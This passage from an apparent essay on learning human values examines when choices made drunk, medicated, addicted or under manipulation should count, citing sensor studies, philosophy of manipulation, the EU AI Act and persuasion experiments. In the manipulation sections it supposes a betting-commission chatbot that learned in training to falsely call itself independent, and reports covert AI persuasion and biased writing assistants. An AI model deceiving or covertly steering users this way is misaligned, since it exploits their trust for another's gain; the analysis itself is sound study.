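Tom's case is the clearest one against baselines. An assistant that followed either his state before the drug or the majority of his record would decline invitations on his behalf and let him stay in bed. Most people would trust the treated Tom, and he would probably agree, though the treatment also shaped that opinion. A designer could get that answer by moving the baseline to before the depression, but this assumes that the depression was the influence and the drug removed it, which is the judgement the baseline was supposed to supply. His natural course might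 also give that answer, because depression sometimes lifts without treatment, but nobody knows whether his would have.

Comparison with a baseline works best in Alan's case. He didn't gamble before he took the drug, and patients like him usually stop, or gamble much less, when a doctor reduces the dose or withdraws the drug. This is good evidence that the drug caused the gambling. Most patients never develop the problem, but that doesn't count against this conclusion, because a drug can affect people differently. Someone could still argue from this difference that the drug brought out a desire Alan already had.

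Stopping the drug can't settle that argument. If Tom's depression returns when he stops taking his antidepressant, his record has the same pattern as Alan's. Each man made one set of choices before the drug, another while taking it, and the first set again afterwards. This pattern suggests that each drug caused the change, although withdrawal from an antidepressant can resemble a relapse, and some people stay well after stopping. Yet most people would trust Tom's choices on his drug and distrust Alan's bets on his.

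It also wouldn't make sense to discard everything Alan did while taking the drug. The drug lets him move more easily, and he may have used that freedom to visit friends and take up gardening. An assistant that learned only from his unmedicated choices might conclude that he likes to stay at home. The sensible rule excludes the gambling and keeps the gardening, although the same drug made both possible. Alan neither gambled nor gardened before the drug, so comparing him with his earlier self doesn't yield this rule, and neither does measuring how long he spent in each state.

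## Physiological markers of intoxication

Counting evenings and comparing them with a baseline both require knowing when Dana had been drinking, and people often don't report this accurately. *Current approaches using remote monitoring technology in alcohol use disorder (AUD)* (2025), a review, describes a three-month study in which skin sensors detected drinking in about 92% of patients, although only 47% reported any. A designer could therefore measure alcohol instead of asking about it, and let the reading decide which choices count. The method has four steps:

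1. A sensor measures something that drinking changes, such as the alcohol in a person's breath or sweat.
2. Software estimates the concentration of alcohol in the blood.
3. A threshold sorts the estimate into "sober" or "drinking".
4. The system drops the choices made above the threshold, or gives them less weight.

Estimating a person's alcohol concentration is an engineering problem, but choosing a threshold above which to distrust their choices requires an assumption about how alcohol affects their values.

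### From breath and sweat to blood alcohol

Breath gives the best estimate of blood alcohol without a needle. *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* (Pirooz, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a car sensor that needs no mouthpiece and gives a result within seconds. Cabin air dilutes the driver's breath before it reaches the sensor, so the sensor also measures carbon dioxide, which makes up about 5% of exhaled breath. If the sampled air contains only 1% carbon dioxide, the software multiplies the alcohol reading by roughly five. Among 70 volunteers, the readings had a correlation of 0.89 with blood samples.

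One source of error is converting breath alcohol to blood alcohol. US breath tests assume that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath, but the ratio in real people ranges from about 1,130 to 2,990. A reading that converts to 0.08%, the driving limit in most US states, could therefore come from someone whose blood alcohol is really 0.04% or 0.11%.

A wristband suits a personal assistant better, because Dana can wear it without having to think about it. It detects alcohol leaving through the skin, which is about 1% of what a person drinks. In *A wearable alcohol biosensor*, Fairbairn, Han and colleagues (2025) tested one on 100 regular drinkers, who drank measured doses in three laboratory sessions and took breath tests in daily life for two weeks. In the laboratory they also cycled, moved their arms and used products like hand sanitiser, all of which can interfere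 with the sensor's readings. Overall, the software correctly identified 89.8% of drinking moments (its sensitivity) and 90.6% of sober ones (its specificity). In daily life alone, the figures were 84.2% and 88.8%.

Alcohol readings from the skin lag behind breath readings. The wristband detected about 70% of drinking in the first half hour after a breath test turned positive, and 92% over the next hour and a half. *Accuracy of Wearable Transdermal Alcohol Sensors*, a 2022 review, reports that readings from one wristband peaked 24 minutes after breath alcohol, and those from an ankle bracelet two hours after. In another study the average delay was four and a half hours. These delays matter less for a system that learns at the end of the week than for a car that checks for alcohol before starting, because the system can also use readings taken after the choice.

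Wristbands are much worse at measuring how much someone has drunk than at detecting whether they have drunk at all. When Fairbairn and colleagues looked only at drinking moments, the software correctly identified 59% of those with an alcohol concentration of 0.08% or higher and 77% of those below it. *Accuracy of transdermal alcohol monitoring devices in a laboratory setting* (2023) tested two skin sensors. Both appeared to detect every drinking session, but one sensor's readings correlated with breath alcohol at only one of 15 time points, and the other's at none.

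Other devices measure alcohol's effects on the body. In *Detecting Ethanol Intoxication and Impairment Using Wearable Biosensors*, Kaczor, Golleru and colleagues (2026) recorded heart rate, skin signals and movement from the wrists of 28 people drinking at a police academy, and identified impairment with up to 80% accuracy. A review, *Leveraging Machine Learning to Advance Alcohol Research* (2026), lists a study that used phones to estimate the blood alcohol of 65 people from the way they walked. *On-body measure of reaction time correlates with intoxication level* (2026) describes a wearable test that distinguished people above the driving limit from people below it, but only as groups. The wearer also has to stop to take the test.

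### The same concentration can have different effects

Even a perfect measurement of blood alcohol wouldn't show how drunk someone is, because bodies adapt. A regular drinker's liver gets better at breaking down alcohol, which Bernheim and Rangel (2002) call metabolic tolerance in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*. Sensors can account for this, since the same drinks then produce a lower reading. But the nervous system adapts too, so an experienced drinker at 0.08% may be steadier than a novice at 0.05%. Within a single evening, people also tend to do worse at a given concentration while it is rising than while it is falling.

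Cannabis intoxication is harder to detect than alcohol intoxication. THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, peaks in the blood within minutes of smoking and then drops quickly as it moves into the brain and fat, while the impairment can last for hours. Fat releases THC slowly, so a daily user may still test positive days after last smoking. Someone who has eaten cannabis can be very intoxicated with a low blood level. A THC threshold would therefore miss some intoxicated people and flag some sober ones, however accurate the sensor. In *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the US road safety regulator NHTSA left drugs other than alcohol out of its plans for detectors in cars, citing immature technology and a lack of testing protocols.

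### What sensor errors do to Dana's record

Suppose Dana wears a wristband with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its errors do not depend on whether she saves or bets. The table shows what we would expect from her 100 evenings.

| Evenings | Number | Saves | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no alarm | 63 | 56.7 | 90% |
| Drinking, missed | 3 | 0.6 | 20% |
| All kept | 66 | 57.3 | 87% |
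| Sober, false alarm | 7 | 6.3 | 90% |
| Drinking, detected | 27 | 5.4 | 20% |
| All dropped | 34 | 11.7 | 34% |

The 66 remaining evenings give a utility gap of 1.9 in favour of saving, compared with 2.2 for her truly sober evenings. With the accuracy that Fairbairn and colleagues found in daily life, the gap would be 1.7. Both estimates are much closer to 2.2 than the 0.8 from the pooled record is.

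The same wristband works less well if Dana drinks more often. If she drank on 90 evenings out of 100, it would correctly keep nine of the ten sober evenings but wrongly keep nine of the 90 drinking evenings. The saving rate among the kept evenings would be 55%.

Weighting each evening by its chance of being sober is less accurate here than dropping the evenings with an alarm. An evening with an alarm has a 7 in 34 chance of being sober, and one without has a 63 in 66 chance. With these weights, the system estimates a saving rate of 82%, because the 27 detected drinking evenings still count a little.

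A designer who knows the error rates can do better. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, 34 alarms in 100 evenings imply that Dana drank on 30 of them, which gives the mixture of sober and drinking evenings in each group. If s is her saving rate when sober and d her rate when drinking, then

$$\tfrac{63}{66}s + \tfrac{3}{66}d = \tfrac{57.3}{66}, \qquad \tfrac{7}{34}s + \tfrac{27}{34}d = \tfrac{11.7}{34}$$

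The solution is s = 0.9 and d = 0.2, which are her true rates. Estimates from a real record would include some chance variation, but a mediocre sensor is not a serious obstacle if its error rates are known and its errors are independent of her choices.

They may not be independent. If Dana took the wristband off on 10 of the 24 evenings when she drinks and bets, and the system treated missing readings as sober, it would keep 75 evenings, with a saving rate of 76% and a gap of 1.2. *Development of an alcohol biosensor non-wear algorithm* (2025) addresses part of this problem with software that detects when the wearer has removed the device. The system could then drop those 10 evenings too, and the rate would return to 88%.

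### Losing the parties

Exclusion can remove almost all evenings of one kind. Suppose 20 of Dana's 100 evenings were parties and she drank at 18 of them. On average, the record would keep 1.8 of the two sober parties, along with 1.8 parties where the wristband missed her drinking. She would have been drinking at about half of the three or four parties that remained.

If Dana is then at a party and asks her assistant to put £20 towards a stranded friend's taxi, the assistant has to extrapolate from her sober evenings, most of which she spent elsewhere. This assumes that she values money the same way among friends as she does at home. A perfect sensor would remove the contamination but leave only two parties to learn from, and those may be unusual, perhaps because she was driving, or had a cold and left early.

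The designer could make an exception and use data from the drinking evenings wherever sober data are scarce, treating the resulting estimates as uncertain. That seems sensible, but the designer would then be accepting that choices made above the threshold are some evidence of what Dana values, and would have to explain why those choices are evidence about the taxi but not about the bet.

### Exposure and distortion

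Even a perfect sensor would show only that alcohol had reached Dana's blood, not whether it distorted her values. In the version of her story where she has social anxiety, the same rule, applied with an equally good test for her medication, would exclude the evenings that many people would trust most.

An official threshold doesn't supply the missing judgement, because legislators set driving limits to prevent crashes. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was at or above 0.08%. Pirooz and colleagues cite research in which driving performance typically falls by 40% to 60% at that level. The *Prevent Impaired Driving Advocacy Toolkit* (2026), from the American motoring organisation AAA, recommends lowering the limit to 0.05%. US states set lower limits for commercial drivers, and some allow underage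 drivers no alcohol at all.

These differences make sense for road safety, since a lorry can do more damage than a car, but they don't show when alcohol distorts a person's preferences. Alcohol doesn't distort a lorry driver's preferences at a lower concentration than a car driver's. If Dana's state lowered its limit to 0.05%, her assistant would start ignoring some of her choices even though she hadn't changed.

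The purpose also determines how many errors are tolerable. NHTSA has not yet required alcohol detectors in cars, partly because Americans make about 227 billion trips a year and even 99.9% accuracy could produce millions of mistakes. A false alarm in a car can strand a sober driver, whereas Dana's assistant loses one evening of data if her wristband gives a false alarm.

A designer could instead set the threshold at the blood alcohol concentration where Dana starts to bet more. If that were 0.03%, the threshold would identify the level at which alcohol changes her behaviour, but not which of her choices misrepresent her.

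Measuring impairment comes closer to what people worry about than measuring an intoxicant's concentration does, but having slow reactions is different from having distorted values. A nurse at the end of a night shift may react slowly and still know exactly what she wants. Bob could pass every reaction-time test even after the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

### Hunger that people don't report

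Physiological markers may detect influences that people can't report. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* (Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues, 2018) analyses data from 46 students who came to a laboratory twice after fasting for 12 hours and were given breakfast on only one of the visits. Each time, they rated their hunger and gave saliva samples, in which the researchers measured amylase, a digestive enzyme that increases after eating. They also chose between a guaranteed 10 shekels and various lotteries, accepted or rejected offers to split 20 shekels, and took a test of whether their choices were consistent, based on the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

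On the visit without breakfast, students whose amylase indicated more hunger were more likely to choose the lotteries and distinguished more sharply between fair and unfair offers. Their own hunger ratings predicted neither behaviour. Neither amylase nor the ratings had a detectable effect on consistency. A system that only asked people whether they were hungry would have missed these patterns.

But the amylase levels and the ratings were not correlated, so it is unclear whether both measure hunger. Shabat-Simon and colleagues attribute this to the ratings, partly because students reported different levels of hunger at the start of the two visits despite identical fasts. But amylase also rises during the day, and its release depends on the part of the nervous system that responds to stress, so it may have reflected something other than hunger. The sample was also small, and the result for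 lotteries was not significant when the prizes were chocolates.

Even if the finding holds, that doesn't mean a system should ignore what people choose before lunch. Watson doesn't regard hunger as a distortion, and neither do Bernheim and Rangel. *Beyond Revealed Preference* treats it as part of what determines how good an option is for someone, so a system could use the marker only to identify when a preference applies.

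### When a cue takes over

Bernheim and Rangel think that evidence about the brain can justify excluding some choices. In one of their examples, a person chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust the choice of x, because she couldn't read the writing. A brain scan that showed damage to her visual system would support the same conclusion. Such evidence gives a better reason to exclude a choice than a blood test can, because it identifies information that she couldn't use when she chose.

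They argue that addiction involves a similar failure. The brain has a system that learns which cues predict rewards, and repeated drug use makes it malfunction around cues associated with the drug. In their model, a person in a "cold" mode considers all the options and their consequences. A cue can switch her into a "hot" mode, in which she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. Past use makes the hot mode more likely.

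Suppose a former smoker always abstains in the cold mode and smokes in the hot mode, which cues trigger on 20% of evenings. A noisy-choice model infers a utility gap of ln 4, or about 1.4, in favour of abstaining. He then moves next door to a tobacconist, and the share of hot evenings rises to 80%. The inferred gap is now −1.4, although what he wants hasn't changed. A value learner using Bernheim and Rangel's model would ignore the hot evenings and rely on what he does in the cold mode, such as taking a longer route home to avoid the shop.

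Several facts support the model. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day trying to, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often than other young male addicts, plausibly because home had fewer cues. Addicts also keep taking drugs after the highs have weakened, and some describe a dose as a mistake while they are taking it.

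A blood test is a poor way to apply the model because it detects the drug, not the cue that triggers the mistake. A sober addict walking past his dealer's corner may be in the hot mode, and someone with the drug in his blood may have taken it deliberately. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, accept that people sometimes take addictive drugs rationally. The exclusion rule should therefore depend on the circumstances of each choice.

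Hot choices may still carry some information about what a person values. Users respond to prices and even cut down when they expect prices to rise, which is surprising if cues override their preferences. This fits the model if it results from plans they make in the cold mode. Lewis (2011) accepts that craving peaks when a drug becomes available and pre-empts rational judgement, but he describes addiction as a recurring series of choices in which people can negotiate between immediate and long-term goals. If he is right, a learner should give less weight to choices made near a cue instead of ignoring them.

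The word "malfunction" also poses a problem. Bernheim and Rangel note that the smell of a barbecue makes people hungry and turns their thoughts to food, and that such mental shortcuts can be efficient. They argue that shortcuts towards drugs are harmful because these focus attention on inappropriate actions "given the individual's objectives and preferences". A system that is still trying to learn those preferences can't apply this test. Defining malfunction by what the brain evolved to do wouldn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann object to the related idea of explaining human biases as good adaptations to an ancestral environment, because it assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

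A more promising standard is to exclude choices based on the brain's false predictions. If a cue makes an addict expect a great high and the high is poor, the prediction was wrong. Excluding his choice for this reason assumes that he took the drug for the high and that choices based on false predictions shouldn't count. Both assumptions are modest for someone who has repeatedly tried to quit and calls each dose a mistake, so the case for excluding some of his choices is strong. But the evidence is about long-term users and familiar cues, so it gives little reason to exclude Dana's drinking evenings.

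### Looking inside Alice's decision

If researchers could follow an entire decision in the brain, they might not need to rely on markers or cues. Alice, the poker player, called Bob's bet either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. Suppose a scan shows that she barely looked at her cards and concentrated on Bob's face. That would be progress, because it would rule out the possibility that she called after working out her chances from her cards.

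Suppose the scan also reveals a signal that gets stronger as Bob acts more confidently, and Alice calls when it is strong. The signal might represent "Bob has the better hand", in which case she wants to lose to him, or "Bob is overacting", in which case she thinks he is bluffing and wants his money. Researchers could learn more by showing her films of people bluffing and of people with good hands, and checking which produce the signal. To apply the result to the game, they would have to assume that the signal means the same thing when Alice watches a stranger on film as when she sits opposite Bob.

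A scan of Dana would need the same kind of interpretation. If researchers found brain activity that predicts whether she will save or bet, they could call it her values in both states, or her values when she is sober and a craving when she is drunk. It would predict her choices equally well under either description.

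## Tests for manipulative social influence

If a friend talks Dana into a bet, testing her blood or sweat won't reveal it. A designer who wants to exclude such bets has to look at how the friend persuaded her.

Suppose Dana is sober on four evenings when she would have saved her £20, but each time somebody's influence leads her to bet it.

- A bookmaker's advert says, correctly, that it offers odds of 5 to 1 on a horse when its rivals offer 4 to 1.
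- Dana has heard another bookmaker's jingle, which consists only of its name, some 300 times during football matches. She opens its app without quite knowing why.
- Her friend Priya wants her to join a betting syndicate and says, "After everything I've done for you?"
- A chatbot that calls itself an independent budgeting coach tells her that she can afford to lose £20. This is true, but the chatbot doesn't mention that its owner earns a commission on every bet.

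The chatbot example is plausible. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The participants did not know that the researchers had selected a fifth of the products for promotion.

Dana's record is the same on all four evenings, and we can't use the regret definition of overriding to tell them apart unless we specify her reward function. Philosophers have proposed tests that examine the influence instead.

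### Four accounts of manipulation

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Akbulut and colleagues used a version of it in their experiments on language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) explains why it is hard to turn into a rule. If an influence has to work without any input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal adverts do, then hardly anything counts. Even nagging usually wouldn't, because the person who gives in has usually thought about it. If any non-rational influence counts, then so do graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Treating emotions as part of reasoning would require saying which appeals to emotion are fair, which is close to the original question. The philosopher Jason Hanna suggests a version between these extremes, at least for some kinds of manipulation,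 in which the influencer intentionally uses non-rational means that make the person's deliberation worse.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The second condition excludes an open sales pitch that someone misses just by not paying attention. Alan Strudler's narrower version covers influence that works only because the person is unaware of it. The usual objection is that nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulative. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, also argues that manipulation is sometimes overt.

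Robert Noggle treated manipulation as a kind of trickery in a 1996 paper. On his account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant to the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make another person fall short of one of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with unwarranted suspicion. Noggle uses the influencer's own standards, so Werner (2024) calls this type of account influencer-centered in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Hanna prefers an objective standard, by which the belief must actually be false or the emotion actually out of place.

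Defining manipulation as trickery doesn't obviously cover pressure, since someone who gives in to nagging may have no false beliefs. Noggle proposed in 2025 that giving in is also a mistake, because the person acts against their own better judgement. This definition covers both nagging and trickery, but a system still trying to learn Dana's values can't apply it without knowing what her better judgement is.

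Klenk argues that manipulators are indifferent to the other person's reasons. They choose a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons to do what the manipulator wants. He used to call this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made people think of lazy manipulators, when many plan with great care. One of his examples is sharing fake news to show which group one belongs to. A liar wants people to believe something false, whereas the person sharing the news may not care whether they believe it.

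### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies one version of each rule to Dana's four evenings, using Hanna's for the first rule and Noggle's 1996 version for trickery.

| The influence is manipulative if it | Advert | Jingle | Guilt trip | Chatbot | Facts needed about the influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsens her reasoning by non-rational means | No | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Whether they meant to use such means |
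| Is hidden from her | No | Probably | No | Yes | What they concealed, and how well |
| Aims at attitudes the influencer considers faulty | No | Depends | Depends | Yes | What they think is true, relevant or deserved |
| Shows indifference to her reasons | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes | Why they chose this method |

The chatbot's result under the first rule is unclear because the chatbot gave Dana a real reason, but she weighed it without knowing about the commission. The jingle probably counts as hidden because she knows the tune but not how it affects her.

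The advert could count as manipulative only under the indifference rule. Suppose the bookmaker tested 40 adverts and kept the one that brought in the most bets. That advert happened to be accurate, but the bookmaker would have run a misleading one if it had sold better. By Klenk's rule the bookmaker manipulated Dana, although she learned something true and useful. That may be a fair judgement of the bookmaker, but it seems a poor reason to exclude her bet, because better odds are a reason to bet with this bookmaker whatever its motives were.

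The result for the guilt trip depends on what Priya believes. If she thinks Dana owes her a favour, she is reminding Dana of an obligation. If she knows that Dana has repaid her many times over, she is trying to make Dana feel guilt that Priya considers undeserved. Her words are the same in both cases. Under Hanna's objective standard, Priya's opinion doesn't matter, but someone then has to decide whether Dana really owes her anything, which is a moral question.

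To infer Priya's motives from what she says and does, an assistant would need normative assumptions about her as well as about Dana, because neither woman's behaviour determines her motives. Companies are easier to investigate because they leave contracts and test results. No document records what Priya thought, but a regulator could find the commission agreement behind the chatbot.

With chatbots, it is also unclear whose intentions count. Suppose the owner rewarded the chatbot for every bet that followed a conversation, and during training it came to call itself independent because users who believed this bet more. Nobody planned the deception, and the chatbot probably has no view about which beliefs are faulty. Klenk's rule handles this case best, because training that rewards only bets reinforces whatever gets users to bet, whether or not it gives them a reason to. *Types of Social Influence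 and Manipulation Without Intention* likewise discusses recommender systems and generative AI as sources of influence that is neither accidental nor intended.

### Whether manipulation is wrong by definition

"Murder" means wrongful killing, and one could similarly define manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood argues against such definitions because he thinks moral arguments should start from facts that give us reasons to condemn something. If "manipulative" already means wrongful, then calling Priya's remark manipulative can't be an argument that she did wrong.

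Most philosophers share Wood's preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they disagree about how neutral the word should be. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad. For example, he counts it as manipulation to soothe someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. An objection in the encyclopedia is that people usually call an influence manipulative partly to criticise it, and a neutral definition loses that criticism. A compromise is to define manipulation by a feature such as deception, which people have separate reasons to dislike.

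Both kinds of definition cause problems for a designer. If manipulation is defined as wrongful influence, the designer has to decide whether Priya acted wrongly before applying the label, so the label adds nothing to that judgement. If the definition is neutral, the designer can apply it on the facts but needs another premise to conclude that the resulting choice misrepresents Dana's values.

That premise is sometimes false. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has freely decided, on reflection, to leave an abusive partner. She is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Even if he should have found a more honest way to help, her staying away can still be good evidence of what she values. It would be an influenced episode but not a manipulated one, although Irving manipulated her. A rule that excluded every choice produced by manipulation would discard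 her choice. Conversely, if Dana misreads the odds in the accurate advert, her bet may misrepresent her values even though nobody manipulated her.

Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. This advice is useful to designers and to anyone who pays people to label conversations, since two labellers can agree on every feature of a conversation and still disagree about whether to call it manipulative. If a labeller records "concealed a commission" rather than only "manipulative", the assistant can ask whether Dana would have bet if she had known about the commission.

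### The legal test in the EU

Legislators in the European Union had to write a test that courts could apply. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The German regulator sets out the conditions in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, and all of them must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
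3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(a) also requires the distortion to occur "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" and to lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission approved draft guidelines on how to interpret it, which were to apply only after formal adoption, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025). The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are dated 29 July 2025. They are not binding, and authoritative interpretation rests with the EU's Court of Justice, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited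 artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). A July 2026 regulation added two more prohibitions to Article 5, and these have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

Priya and the jingle aren't AI systems, so the ban could apply only to the chatbot, or to the advert if an AI system had chosen it for Dana. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the guidelines don't regard personalised adverts as inherently manipulative. The chatbot's claim to be independent looks deceptive, but losing £20 that Dana can afford is hard to call significant harm. A harm threshold makes more sense for a law that takes products off the market than for an exclusion rule, because a harmless choice can still be bad evidence of what someone values.

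"Materially distorting" behaviour implies some undistorted behaviour to compare it with. In the Act, the phrase partly means causing a person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Researchers could test for that by randomising who talks to the chatbot, but the accurate advert would also meet this condition, since Dana would have saved without it. The two cases therefore differ mostly in whether her decision was informed.

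Someone then has to decide what Dana should know, which might include the odds, the commission, and the fact that bookmakers expect to profit from their customers. Including each item requires a judgement about what is relevant to a bet, and applying the word "appreciably" requires another about how much ignorance is acceptable. Pressure is even harder to assess, because Dana still has all her information when a companion chatbot says "after all the evenings we've spent together". Whether the chatbot impairs her ability to make an informed decision depends on whether an informed decision must also be a calm one.

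The guidelines help somewhat to separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. The law firm Wiggin lists four relevant factors: how transparent the system is, whether its design undermines autonomy, whether it complies with other laws, and whether the user consented. The first factor is close to Susser and colleagues' account, but "undermines autonomy" is about as hard to apply as "bypasses reason".

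The legal test is less demanding than Noggle's about the influencer's state of mind. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. That is hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully", but it would let a court apply the ban to the chatbot that learned in training to call itself independent.

### Large effects and manipulative ones

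A designer can't avoid these questions by measuring how far an influence moves people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) show why in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

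| Influence | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If a designer labelled any shift of more than 5 points as manipulation, the open conversation would count and the covert campaign would not. The hidden-influence rule gives the opposite result, and most people would probably agree with it, because an honest argument can produce a large shift by being a good one, and a covert campaign can fail.

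The covert chatbot had to wait for users to mention the policy, so some of them may have met very little argument, and the experiment therefore doesn't show that concealment makes an argument weak. The researchers think this limit is realistic, since chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, and they conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. But an average shift of 1 point is compatible with a complete reversal in a few people, and a designer would still need to label their later choices.

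The size of an effect also depends on when researchers measure it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue (2026)* reports that conversations with an AI system moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards, but by only 1.9 points when researchers contacted them again in September 2026. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4 points. With the same 5-point threshold, both kinds of conversation would count as manipulation if the effect were measured immediately, but neither would if it were measured in September.

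### Writing with a biased assistant

Experiments on writing assistants come closer to testing whether an influence is hidden. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an assistant that the researchers had configured to suggest text arguing for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards. Most participants didn't notice the assistant's bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing doesn't really feel like being persuaded.

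Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the shift. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports.

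A system that learned a person's values from these posts would partly learn the assistant's opinions. Surveying the writers wouldn't correct this, because their answers moved in the same direction.

The assistants manipulated most of their users according to the hidden-influence rule, but this is less clear under the rule about bypassing reason. *Reactive Writers (2026)* found that people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with. But they could only judge the ideas the assistant showed them, so each acceptance may have been reasonable while the selection was one-sided. The study compares this to how news organisations influence which issues the public considers important. It wasn't designed to establish cause and effect.

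However, an influence isn't manipulative just because the person doesn't notice it. Someone who reads a fair and careful history of prisons may come to oppose the death penalty without realising that the book changed her mind. Susser and colleagues could reply that she would easily work it out if she thought about it, but so might many users of a biased assistant if somebody asked them the right question. Whoever applies the rule then has to decide what counts as "easily".

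Strudler's version of the rule is easier to test because it implies the influence should stop working once people know about it. Researchers can tell a randomly chosen group what the chatbot is trying to do and see how much of the effect remains. Two such experiments had different results.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots (2026)* used 60 UK policy issues on which earlier research had found chatbots to be persuasive. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced the chatbot's effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. In *Just the Facts (2026)*, a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Belief still fell by 9.1 points on average among those who knew it would try to persuade them, and the warning made no detectable difference. Evidence did matter, as a chatbot that could not use facts or reasoned counterarguments did much worse than the others.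 One that supplied facts and counterarguments without instructions to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points.

The effect on conspiracy beliefs therefore didn't seem to depend on concealment, while some of the effect on policy views did. An assistant could run a similar check for Dana by telling her about the budgeting coach's commission and asking whether she still wants to bet. If she does, Strudler's rule gives no reason to exclude later bets she makes knowing this. But this assumes that the influence hasn't changed how she judges such disclosures. After becoming a committed conspiracy theorist, Carroll and colleagues' Bob might hear exactly how the system had converted him and be grateful.

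## Context labels and self-reports in preference data

An assistant can apply a rule about drink or persuasion only if it knows what happened before each choice. Companies train chatbots on ratings from thousands of people, called annotators, so somebody would have to label each rating with the circumstances in which it was given. Without such labels, standard preference learning combines the preferences a person has in different states by the Borda count.

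A label that reads only "influenced" does not give a designer enough information to judge the influence. The table shows a fuller label for an evening when Dana rates a chatbot's advice about money, alongside the closest information in PRISM, a public dataset. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 1,500 people and ratings collected from 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

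| What to record | Dana's label | Closest field in PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Substance and dose | Two large glasses of wine | None |
| Time | Drank at 8 pm, rated at 9.30 pm | When the conversation ended and how long it took |
| Who was present | Priya | None |
| What was said beforehand | Priya called saving "boring" | The conversation with the chatbot, but nothing before it |
| The annotator's own report | "Tipsy, but I meant it" | Reasons for preferring a response, and comments on the conversation |
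| Who assigned the label | Dana, the next morning | None |

A designer could use the time field to pick out late-night ratings, but it wouldn't show which raters had been drinking wine. The conversation history is more useful, but only if it was the chatbot that influenced the rater.

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to study how ratings differ between people, and it is unusually detailed for that purpose. It links each rating to the participant's age, religion, country and own description of their values. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), few datasets have what a system needs to learn individual preferences. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, and recorded their politics, empathy and experience of online abuse, among other things. Lasting traits like these may help explain why two people disagree, but not why the same person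 gives conflicting ratings.

### Deleting, weighting or separating

Suppose the labels exist and are correct. A designer can delete the flagged choices, give them less weight, or learn a separate reward function for each context. For Dana's original hundred evenings, the results are:

| Treatment of the 30 drinking evenings | Inferred utility gap |
|---|---|
| Delete them | 2.2 |
| Count each as a quarter of an evening | 1.6 |
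| Count each as half an evening | 1.2 |
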